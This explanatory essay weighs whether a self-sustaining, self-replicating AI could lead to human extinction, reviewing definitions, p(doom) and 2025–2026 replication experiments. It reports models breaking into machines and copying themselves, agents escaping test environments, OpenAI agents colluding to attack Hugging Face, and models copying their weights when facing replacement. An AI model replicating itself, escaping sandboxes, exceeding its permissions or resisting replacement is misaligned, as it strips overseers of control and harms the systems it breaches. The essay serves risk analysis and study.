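# Could a self-sustaining AI lead to human extinction?

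## What is a self-sustaining AI, and what does p(doom) measure?

A self-sustaining AI is an AI system that obtains the money and computing power it needs to keep running, with no person or organisation maintaining it. Some researchers think its arrival would start an irreversible slide towards the loss of human control or human extinction. Others expect it to be a serious but limited nuisance, like malware that is hard to remove, and still others see it as a sign of danger rather than the cause. People often summarise their view of AI's dangers as a whole with p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

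Suppose someone starts an AI agent on a rented server. The agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, run programs and make payments. It takes small programming jobs from an online marketplace, and customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet to which only the agent holds the key. The server and everything else it uses cost $168 a week, and in an ordinary week it earns $250. After a month or two, it has saved enough to rent a second server from a different company, where it starts a copy of itself. Now two agents are looking for work, and both would keep running even if the person who launched the first lost interest or died. An agent could also keep itself running and spread by stealing passwords or using computers it had broken into.

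### The four properties

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define this kind of system by four properties:

- Operational independence: it does its work without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough money or compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, on which AI models run) to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
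- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change, for instance when a website bans it or a source of income dries up.

Because this definition refers to a "single actor", an agent can meet it and still be stopped by hosting companies, payment services and police acting together.

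An agent can also have some of the properties without the rest, so Qu and colleagues arrange them as a ladder. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the servers, and the agent stops when the sponsor stops. Level 2 begins at break-even, when expected revenue over some period at least covers the costs of the same period:

E[R] ≥ C

The cost C includes running the model, outside tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. If an attempt costs $2 and one in ten succeeds, each paid job costs $20. Money alone does not protect an agent at this level from being shut down. During its first weeks, the agent in the example had a healthy balance but ran on a single server, which the hosting company could easily have turned off.

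Level 3 removes that weakness by copying. A line of copies can outlast the loss of any one of them when new copies appear faster than anyone removes old ones:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If each copy makes another every ten days on average, and hosts delete each copy after twenty, the number of copies grows. If hosts delete them after five days, it shrinks. The inequality doesn't include intelligence, so a mediocre agent can satisfy it when hosts are slow, just as a brilliant one can when hosts are quick. At Level 4, the agent also adapts, so both conditions continue to hold while people try to stop it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent had got this far by April 2026, when they were writing.

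They also limit their analysis to agents that keep the broad objective a developer gave them, such as earning revenue. So a self-sustaining AI need not have rebelled against anyone. It also need not be a superintelligence, unlike the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

### Where the idea came from

The older term is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used it for the abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023 and treats self-replication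 as an essential step in ARA. According to the same paper, Anthropic's version gives more weight to offence, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by one researcher at the organisation, tried to turn the idea into a threshold. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a little money and a copy of its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). It passes if it can earn more than its upkeep, buy more compute, install itself there, deal with the bugs, and produce replicas with about the same starting resources as it had. The researcher worried that nobody knows how to put an upper limit on what such a system might do. It could take a share of the cybercrime or outsourcing business worth billions of dollars, and it could work on improving at something like bioweapons design.

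The threshold concerns what a system could do if somebody set it loose. The tester gives the system its weights and an unmonitored data centre, so the test doesn't measure whether it could escape from its developer. The test is also lenient, because the system only has to get from one copy to a few, and its resistance to opposition only has to be plausible. A model could therefore pass and still fail against real opponents. A system with the abilities that make up ARA is self-sustaining only if it is actually using them to support itself.

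### Four things that people run together

An AI system might copy itself, pay its own costs, operate outside human control, or need no humans to keep running. These are separate properties, and even in ordinary cases a system can have some of them without the others.

| | Copies itself | Covers its own costs | Outside human control | Needs no humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Yes | Takes compute without paying | Often, once released | No |
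| Profitable agent that a company owns | If the company allows it | Yes | No | No |
| Rogue agent on rented servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Makes what it needs | Not necessarily | Yes |

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine through a security flaw. It copies itself very well, and its author may be unable to stop it. It earns no money, but it gets computing time without anyone maintaining it, so it is closer to a self-sustaining system than one might expect. However, it has no other way to spread once the owners of the machines repair the flaw. Traditional malware is typically static and built for one purpose, as Qu and colleagues note, whereas an agent could refine its tactics by observing which ones work. A worm containing a capable language model would be a borderline case, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude it from the category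 of self-sustaining AI just because it steals its compute.

The company's agent is self-sustaining only in the sense that its income covers its costs. The company still holds the bank account, the server contract and the off switch. Control is less clear once the agent starts copies, and it depends a lot on how their wallets are arranged. If every copy pays into and draws on a single wallet that the developer set up, the developer can withdraw the money and leave them all without funds. In another design, each copy keeps a private wallet and passes on part of its surplus, so the developer collects an income from agents he may be unable to stop. Qu and colleagues expect these two designs to appear earlier than fully independent copies because developers profit from them. The first self-sustaining AI might therefore make money for a developer even though no human controls it.

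A rogue AI is one that no person or organisation controls, and many running copies of such systems form an uncontrolled population. A rogue AI need not be hostile. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, has 70 per cent of its rogue AIs pursuing income and 3 per cent pursuing destruction. Those shares are guesses, not evidence of what would happen, but the distinction between uncontrolled and hostile AI is sound. If a rogue AI rents access to a model from an AI company, that company can cut it off. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, so no model supplier can cut off a rogue AI that uses one.

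The rogue agent on rented servers still depends on its customers, the hosting firm, the crews who keep the power on and the factories that make replacement chips. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the prospect of AI takeover in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a much more independent "self-sufficient AI population", which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. That would take robots, power plants, mines and chip factories as well as capable software. She thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years. It could arise under human direction as companies automate their own supply chains, so self-sufficient AI need not be rogue. An AI that is self-sustaining in the sense that it keeps up its server payments can be far from self-sufficient.

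### What counts as doom

The bad outcomes also need to be distinguished. A self-sustaining AI might do damage by emptying bank accounts or locking hospitals out of their records. It might help cause mass death. It might play a part in an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, though people might survive, perhaps comfortably. Finally, it might lead to human extinction.

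*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes the most severe AI risks by whether humanity can recover. A risk is catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and humanity can eventually recover. It is existential when humanity can never recover its full potential. By this definition, a permanent takeover could be existential even if nobody died, while a pandemic that killed a billion people would not be if the survivors could rebuild. Asking whether AI will kill everyone is therefore different from asking whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, and much of the difference comes from takeovers that leave survivors.

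p(doom) papers over this gap. Some speakers mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains to general readers, adding that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains of the same ambiguity and counts takeover, extinction, extinction due to takeover and the loss of all value among the candidates.

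Two forecasters who agree about the risk of extinction through AI takeover can appear to disagree about whether humanity will survive if they use "doom" to mean takeover. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a takeover this century at 50 per cent and thinks that one takeover in five would leave nobody alive. Ben puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent and expects that it would leave no survivors. Both therefore put the chance of extinction through takeover at 10 per cent, but Ana's p(doom) is 50 per cent and Ben's is 10 per cent.

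Differences in the time period and the assumed conditions cause as much confusion. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists several readings of the term: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after artificial general intelligence arrives, given that it arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives. The same person can consistently give very different answers to these. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does, would answer 50 per cent to the last reading, but 10 per cent if asked for the chance that superintelligence arrives this century and kills everyone. Readers discussing the article on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that someone who expects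 today's language models to stall, but expects their replacements to be hard to align with human wishes, might give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

Some people give more precise estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate specifies an outcome and a period, but not what governments and companies do in the meantime. That omission bothers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he asks for doom figures that are conditional on action, and points out that people with the same number may hold wildly different views. One forecaster may say 10 per cent because she expects a treaty to halt the most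 dangerous projects, another because he thinks AI is easy to make safe. Only the first has a reason to campaign for the treaty. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

### Three senses of "trigger"

Someone's p(doom) might rise on the news that a self-sustaining AI is at large, either because they expect this system to cause the catastrophe or because they have learned that AI is further along than they had believed. The increase alone doesn't show which. People who call the event a trigger can mean either, and the word covers at least three claims.

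The boldest claim is that a self-sustaining AI would be a sufficient cause of catastrophe, meaning that once it is running, catastrophe follows without further bad luck and whatever anyone does. Hardly any argument for worry needs a claim this strong. It is enough that a self-sustaining AI raises the chance of catastrophe by causing later steps towards it, and this is the useful sense of "trigger".

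A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control by any means they would accept. For example, switching off every data centre on Earth might remove almost any software, but people might refuse to do it. The moment could pass without anyone noticing. It could also come long after the first self-sustaining AI appeared, once there were many copies or society had come to depend on them. People might survive even after losing control permanently.

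The third claim is that the event would be a warning sign of danger rather than its cause, so preventing the event would not prevent the danger. When ARC Evals announced the report that introduced ARA, it described its work as a way to provide "early warnings" of models with dangerous capabilities. Someone can accept this claim and still think the first self-copying agent would be fairly harmless.

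Finding and shutting down every copy of the first self-sustaining AI would substantially reduce the risk of extinction if that system would itself trigger it. If the system is only a sign of the danger, shutting it down may still prevent a good deal of fraud, but the larger danger would remain because someone could build the next model. The system could be partly a trigger and partly a sign, in a proportion nobody knows.

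### The chain an extinction argument needs

To get from a self-sustaining AI to human extinction, an argument has to establish six claims:

1. The system arises, by accident, by escape or because someone launches it.
2. It, or the population descended from it, grows past the point where people can contain it.
3. It turns against human interests.
4. It gains control over humanity's future, alone or together with other AI systems.
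5. It can do without people.
6. It kills everyone.

The four properties that define a self-sovereign agent supply the first claim and part of the second. An agent could have all four and only build websites for small hotels. People usually support the third claim with one of two ideas, neither of which follows from the definition, so each needs its own defence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and gather resources. The selection argument is that copying with variation favours AI systems that survive and spread, whatever goals they started with.

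The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six links' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held. If every link has a probability of 80 per cent, the product is about 26 per cent, and at 50 per cent it falls below 2 per cent. Forgetting the assumption about earlier links can make the chain seem less likely than it is. A system that has already overcome serious efforts to contain it is probably very capable, which makes the next links more likely than they would seem if considered on their own.

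The links need not occur in the order listed. Planned Obsolescence allows that AI systems could take over while still depending on people for key physical work, or could manipulate people into building what they need to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems would need self-sufficiency before they killed everyone because otherwise they would not survive our extinction. This reasoning applies to a system that acts to preserve itself and understands what it depends on. A system that made a mistake, or that cared about some result more than its own survival, could skip the fifth link. Extinction also need not start with the first link. An AI that never left its developer's data centre might still turn against people and gain control from there, so someone who thinks self-sustaining AI will never arise can still have a high p(doom).

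## Can present AI systems copy and maintain themselves?

In tests, AI systems can already copy themselves from one computer to another if someone tells them to and the other computer is poorly protected. It is much less clear whether they could then keep themselves running. Most experiments end soon after the copy starts working, but a self-sustaining AI would have to keep buying or stealing compute for months while hosting companies and police tried to remove it.

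### Copying to a machine that is already open

To copy itself, an agent has to move its model's weights, its instructions and its harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) to another machine, then get the model running there. For an open-weight model, this is ordinary but fiddly systems administration. An agent that uses a commercial model such as Claude or GPT has no weights to move, because they stay on the company's servers.

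Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the easiest case, in which the agent doesn't need to break into anything. In their first study, two systems made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. In a second study, from March 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded when told to copy themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the first study, accepts that the systems copied both weights and harness and worked around errors. But there were few trials and the task was simple. The systems also fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which requires a system to copy itself and earn more than its upkeep.

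The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also studied the steps before and after copying. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four domains: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, replicating onto new compute, and persisting on that compute for long periods. The models of the time did well at obtaining compute, including tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but AISI reports that they struggled to install themselves and to keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

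Success on the separate tasks doesn't show that an agent can do the whole job, as AISI itself warns. If the job has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will finish only 36 per cent of its attempts unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. RepliBench's measure also gives a model ten attempts at a task, which an agent would not get if its only server went offline. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on this measure in 15 of the 20 task families.

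### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested the whole copying process at once. Each run used two machines, one holding the agent and the other running a web application with a single, easily exploited security flaw and no other defences. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

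| Model | Released | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

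These samples are small. With 36 counted runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent, but sampling error can't explain the rise from 6 per cent to 81. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, said that the new development was the trajectory, with both companies' gains coming within 12 months. Going by the release dates, the gains took nine months for Anthropic's models and seven for OpenAI's.

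In the 81 per cent of runs where it succeeded, Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, because it had no access to its own weights. Only the open-weight models in this experiment copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B is a much weaker system that managed the same task in 19 per cent of runs, so a chain of copies started by Opus 4.6 would have an 81 per cent success rate in the first generation and 19 per cent after that.

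The main obstacle came after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of counted runs, but in only 26 per cent did the helper agent it started go on to find the model files it was supposed to copy. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in tedious technical work, which AI companies are trying hard to make their models better at for commercial reasons. Training an agent to set up servers for paying customers, for example, will also make it better at setting up a server for itself.

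Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The experimenters had prepared each target and arranged for each copy to find the next one, so the copies didn't have to search the internet for targets.

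That was one successful chain, and chains are much less reliable than it suggests. In the repeated tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. With only one attempt per copy, it would get through all three about once in a thousand tries. A real agent could try again. At a 6 per cent success rate, it would need about 17 attempts on average for each new copy, so a low rate slows replication without necessarily stopping it. It matters a lot whether a failed attempt alerts someone, and these tests had no defenders.

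### Running on stolen and feeble hardware

Every target in Palisade's experiment had at least one powerful graphics chip of the kind that large models need, but most office computers don't have one. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having a few infected machines run the model for the others.

Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches, whereas a traditional worm depends on flaws that its author chose in advance. It runs the model on infected machines that have suitable chips, so further infections cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could withdraw the model. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an agent that drafts a plan, checks it against what it has already tried, acts, and then assesses its progress. The researchers left parts of the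 design out of the public version.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, five of which had graphics chips, according to the summary in BestHub's *Self‑Replicating AI Worm Uses Local Open‑Weight Models to Scan CVEs and Propagate*. On average, it copied itself to about 20 machines, or 62 per cent of the network, and its chains of copies were about five generations long. The worm comes closer to a self-sustaining AI than Palisade's agents do because it takes the compute it needs from the machines it infects. But every machine on the network had at least one real security flaw, and the test can't show how long the worm would last once the owners of a real network started disconnecting machines.

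In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, asked whether a replicator could do without powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman's paper was the first detailed attempt to explain how something like that could happen.

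The evidence comes from several experiments with different models, though news reports often treated these as a single experiment. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips. When each instance left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives the final figure as a range, from 61 to 84 per cent. Either way, successive copies could become more competent by passing on a text file, without anyone retraining the model.

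In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them. No single box had enough memory to hold the model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the model wrote about 18 words a minute, slower than most people type.

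At that speed, the AI would take a long time just to install itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports Anthropic's estimate that setting up inference on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. Splitting a model across 15 television boxes also creates a maintenance problem, because an owner who unplugs one box can stop the model unless another box has a copy of the same part.

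A large fleet wouldn't be very powerful either. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control), infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined output of about 40 H100s, a data-centre chip that is no longer the newest. Zhou and Freeman point out that a real replicator could also use better hardware, and that not every hijacked device would need to hold part of a model. But their experiments didn't show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

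In the most complete test of replication, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with a port that required no login. An agent had to move from one machine to the next, copying files and starting a model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

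GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device and never copied itself. Zhou and Freeman worry that defenders couldn't stop a replicator of this kind by turning off any one machine, but in their own test, turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have been enough. They acknowledge this limitation, and they call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the ports were unprotected.

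So the models that could do the job reliably were too big for the devices. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, found the same trade-off at home. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second, which is faster than he reads. It passed six of his eight checks. In one failure, it issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of three permitted devices. The version with 4 billion parameters might have avoided the mistake, but it needed more memory than the computer could spare. Saxton tested only six prompts on one evening, and he wasn't testing replication, but the results give a fair idea of how unreliable a very small model can be at simple tasks. He also quotes Zhou and Freeman's summary of the situation on 12 October 2026: "We don't yet have a full rogue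 replicator".

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one with at most 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this estimate rough. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

Even if the projection is right about the index, it could be wrong about replication, because two models with the same overall score can differ in how well they recover from a failed installation at step 40 of a long job. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could pass a test on imitation devices with open ports, but that wouldn't be enough to spread in the wild. It would still have to get past real security, and a model with 30 billion parameters would still need a whole group of television boxes.

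Palisade's results make it plausible that models can improve rapidly without getting larger. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 counted runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, produced four in 31. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter limit, had already completed a full replication chain across three continents by May. That seems to conflict with Zhou and Freeman's finding that small models can't reliably complete the process, but much of the difference is probably due to the tests. Palisade's model had a powerful chip on every machine, could hand part of the work to a helper agent, and was counted as successful even though it failed two times in three. A small model can therefore already replicate itself under favourable conditions, but it is doubtful whether it can do so reliably on bad hardware.

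Outside experts disagreed about how newsworthy these results were. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, complained that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. He has a good case on self-replication and hacking, at least for the GLM-5.2 test, in which one model installed another without having to break in. His criticism doesn't apply to Palisade's experiment, where open-weight models broke in and copied themselves.

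Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider AI models spreading on their own after the rogue behaviour of the previous three months. But she warned against reading the scenario as a prediction, and said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The two replies are compatible, because Martin was denying that the experiments amounted to a present emergency, while Ji was talking about what might come later. Zhou and Freeman had not quite claimed there was a present emergency.

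Michael Bailey, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive but leaves open what form they will take. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that Mirai, a botnet that helped knock Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device. Its creators had to do some work for each new kind, which AI might do for them. On this view, AI makes botnets easier to build and more adaptable but doesn't make them do anything new. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to become really worried, only about half a year from Anthropic's date.

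### Staying alive after the copy starts

There is far less evidence about maintenance than about copying. Persistence was one of the areas where models did poorly in RepliBench. Palisade's chain of copies ran for less than three hours before the experimenters stopped it. The last copy was still working, so the chain could in principle have continued, but nobody was trying to remove it, and Palisade was paying for the rented machine that each copy ran on.

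These experiments also provide little evidence about whether an agent could support itself financially. The agents in Palisade's and Toronto's tests broke into machines, and Anthropic's accessed open ones, so none of them had to find customers, keep accounts or cover a monthly bill. The self-sustaining agent that earns money from small programming jobs is therefore more hypothetical than the one that steals computing power. In a partial exception mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing time into money, but to support itself an agent must also spend that money on its own upkeep.

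An agent can avoid moving huge weight files by leaving the model behind. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents whose character and instructions are stored in a few small text files. Such an agent could copy the files to another server and connect them to a model there. The post mentions Moltbunker, a project meant to let an agent run a copy of itself on a system outside any person's direct control. Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but the post describes a working equivalent within a year as plausible. This kind of copying is very easy, but the copy still needs a model, which it must either rent from a company that can close the account or run on suitable hardware of its own.

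Different experiments have solved different parts of the problem. Text files are easy to copy but depend on a supplier, small models fit on cheap devices but make too many mistakes, and large models are competent but need expensive machines that owners tend to watch. Someone building a self-sustaining AI might try to avoid these weaknesses with a hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and calls on a model only when something unexpected happens. According to Tom's Hardware, this could give malware some of the benefits of AI without running a model constantly on every infected device.

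### Would a system do it without instructions?

In the experiments so far, a person told the agent to replicate or attack, so the results measure ability. Air and colleagues distinguish ability from propensity, which is whether a system seeks to copy itself at all, and describe two earlier studies of propensity. In one, more than half of the language models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of servers. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning they would be replaced.

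Neither result shows a settled desire to survive. A model in charge of an overloaded service might start a second copy because a competent engineer would do so. The second finding is more worrying, but the models behaved that way only sometimes, in a situation that researchers had designed to bring it out. There is also some evidence of reluctance, since GPT-5.4 refused Palisade's instructions in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124. Opus 4.6, by far the most successful model, refused in only 4 of 40. The prompts often described the task as a security exercise or research, so the refusals partly reflect how readily a model accepted that description.

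A model's inclination to copy itself matters less if a person starts the process on purpose. In Palisade's chain, every agent passed the original prompt to its copy, and the last copy was ready to follow it. A criminal could start a similar chain, in which each copy would receive the instruction to spread along with the weights. The first step toward extinction, the emergence of a self-sustaining AI, could therefore happen if a sufficiently capable model obeys someone reckless, even if the model isn't inclined to escape.

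In the incidents of 2026, AI agents did act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be understanding how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out.

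The attack is strong evidence that agents can break out of a test environment, cooperate on a large scale and attack a real company without being asked to. To maintain themselves, the agents would also have had to obtain compute that OpenAI didn't control and keep running on it after OpenAI stopped the test, and none of these findings establishes that they did. Their apparent motive doesn't suggest it either, since an agent that wants to know how a test is scored has no obvious reason to continue after the test ends. The delay is still troubling, because if a company can take more than a week to recognise an attack by its own agents, a system trying to establish itself elsewhere might have that long to do it.

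Anthropic's models also got into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anadolu Agency reported that they breached three organisations and that a malicious software package made by one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The package spread, but it was not a copy of the model. The episode is better evidence of careless testing than of any inclination to escape, because the models were doing roughly what the testers had asked, but on real systems.

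### How good is the evidence as a whole?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The reviewers asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply in the real world. They then combined the answers into a verdict on each property.

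They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", but gave autonomous replication the lower rating of "speculative". They had only two studies of replication, and the findings conflicted. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "speculative" doesn't mean that replication is unlikely.

The review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, before GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments. Its rating of whether AI systems can copy themselves is probably out of date because of Palisade's results. But its main criticism still applies. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to the real world, and the newer experiments share that weakness because they used easy targets, open ports and small sealed networks with no active defenders.

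Better experiments could narrow the gap but probably can't close it. They could add defenders who try to find and delete the copies, or run for weeks on a fixed budget. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The most direct way to learn whether a replicator can survive on the public internet is to release one, and if it survived, the researchers might not be able to get it back.

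## How large could an uncontrolled AI population grow?

An uncontrolled population of AI agents could double every week for a while, but a small fall in its earnings or a modest effort to delete copies could stop the growth. Nobody has a population like this to measure, so estimates of its size rest on arithmetic, experience with botnets, and guesses about how the economy will change once AI agents are common.

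### Earnings, copying and removal

For agents that pay their own way, the speed of growth depends on how much each one has left over after paying for its server, and on how quickly people delete copies:

growth rate = (income − running cost) / cost of starting a copy − removal rate

Income and running cost are per copy per day, and the removal rate is the share of copies that people shut down each day.

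Suppose each agent's server costs $1 an hour and the agent earns $1.10 an hour. It saves 10 cents an hour, or $2.40 a day. If starting a copy costs $24, each agent can fund a tenth of a new copy every day. If no copies are removed, the population doubles in about seven days, and one agent becomes roughly a million after 20 weeks. If hosting companies delete 10 per cent of the copies each day, the population doesn't grow.

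The margin in this example is thin, so small changes in income have large effects. The agents would copy themselves twice as fast if they earned $1.20 an hour, and would stop copying at $1.00 even if nobody was trying to remove them.

Luck also matters a lot at the start. If agents copy themselves at a rate of 10 per cent a day and hosts delete them at 5 per cent a day, the population grows on average, but one that starts with a single agent still has a 50 per cent chance of dying out. If it starts with ten agents, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, provided their fates are independent. Several failed outbreaks would therefore be only weak evidence that a later one would fail too.

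### Renting, buying and stealing

A new copy is cheap to start on a rented server, but the server's owner can delete it. Buying hardware is safer but much slower. Suppose a chip costs $24,000 and uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. An agent earning $1.10 an hour would save $24 a day and need 1,000 days to pay for another chip. If agents pooled their savings, the population would take nearly two years to double. At $10 an hour, it would double in about ten weeks. A population of agents with ordinary earnings can therefore grow quickly only on hardware that belongs to someone else.

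An agent that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to rent or buy its own. Its growth depends on how often it attacks, how often it succeeds, and how long it keeps each machine. Two attempts a day with a 5 per cent success rate would produce a tenth of a new copy a day, the same as in the rental example. Zhou and Freeman, whose experiments at Anthropic involved household devices, expect a replicator of that kind to have a doubling time of days, according to NDTV. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them describing several possible forms of replication: a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a model that breaches data centres quickly, and one that scams people for computing credits.

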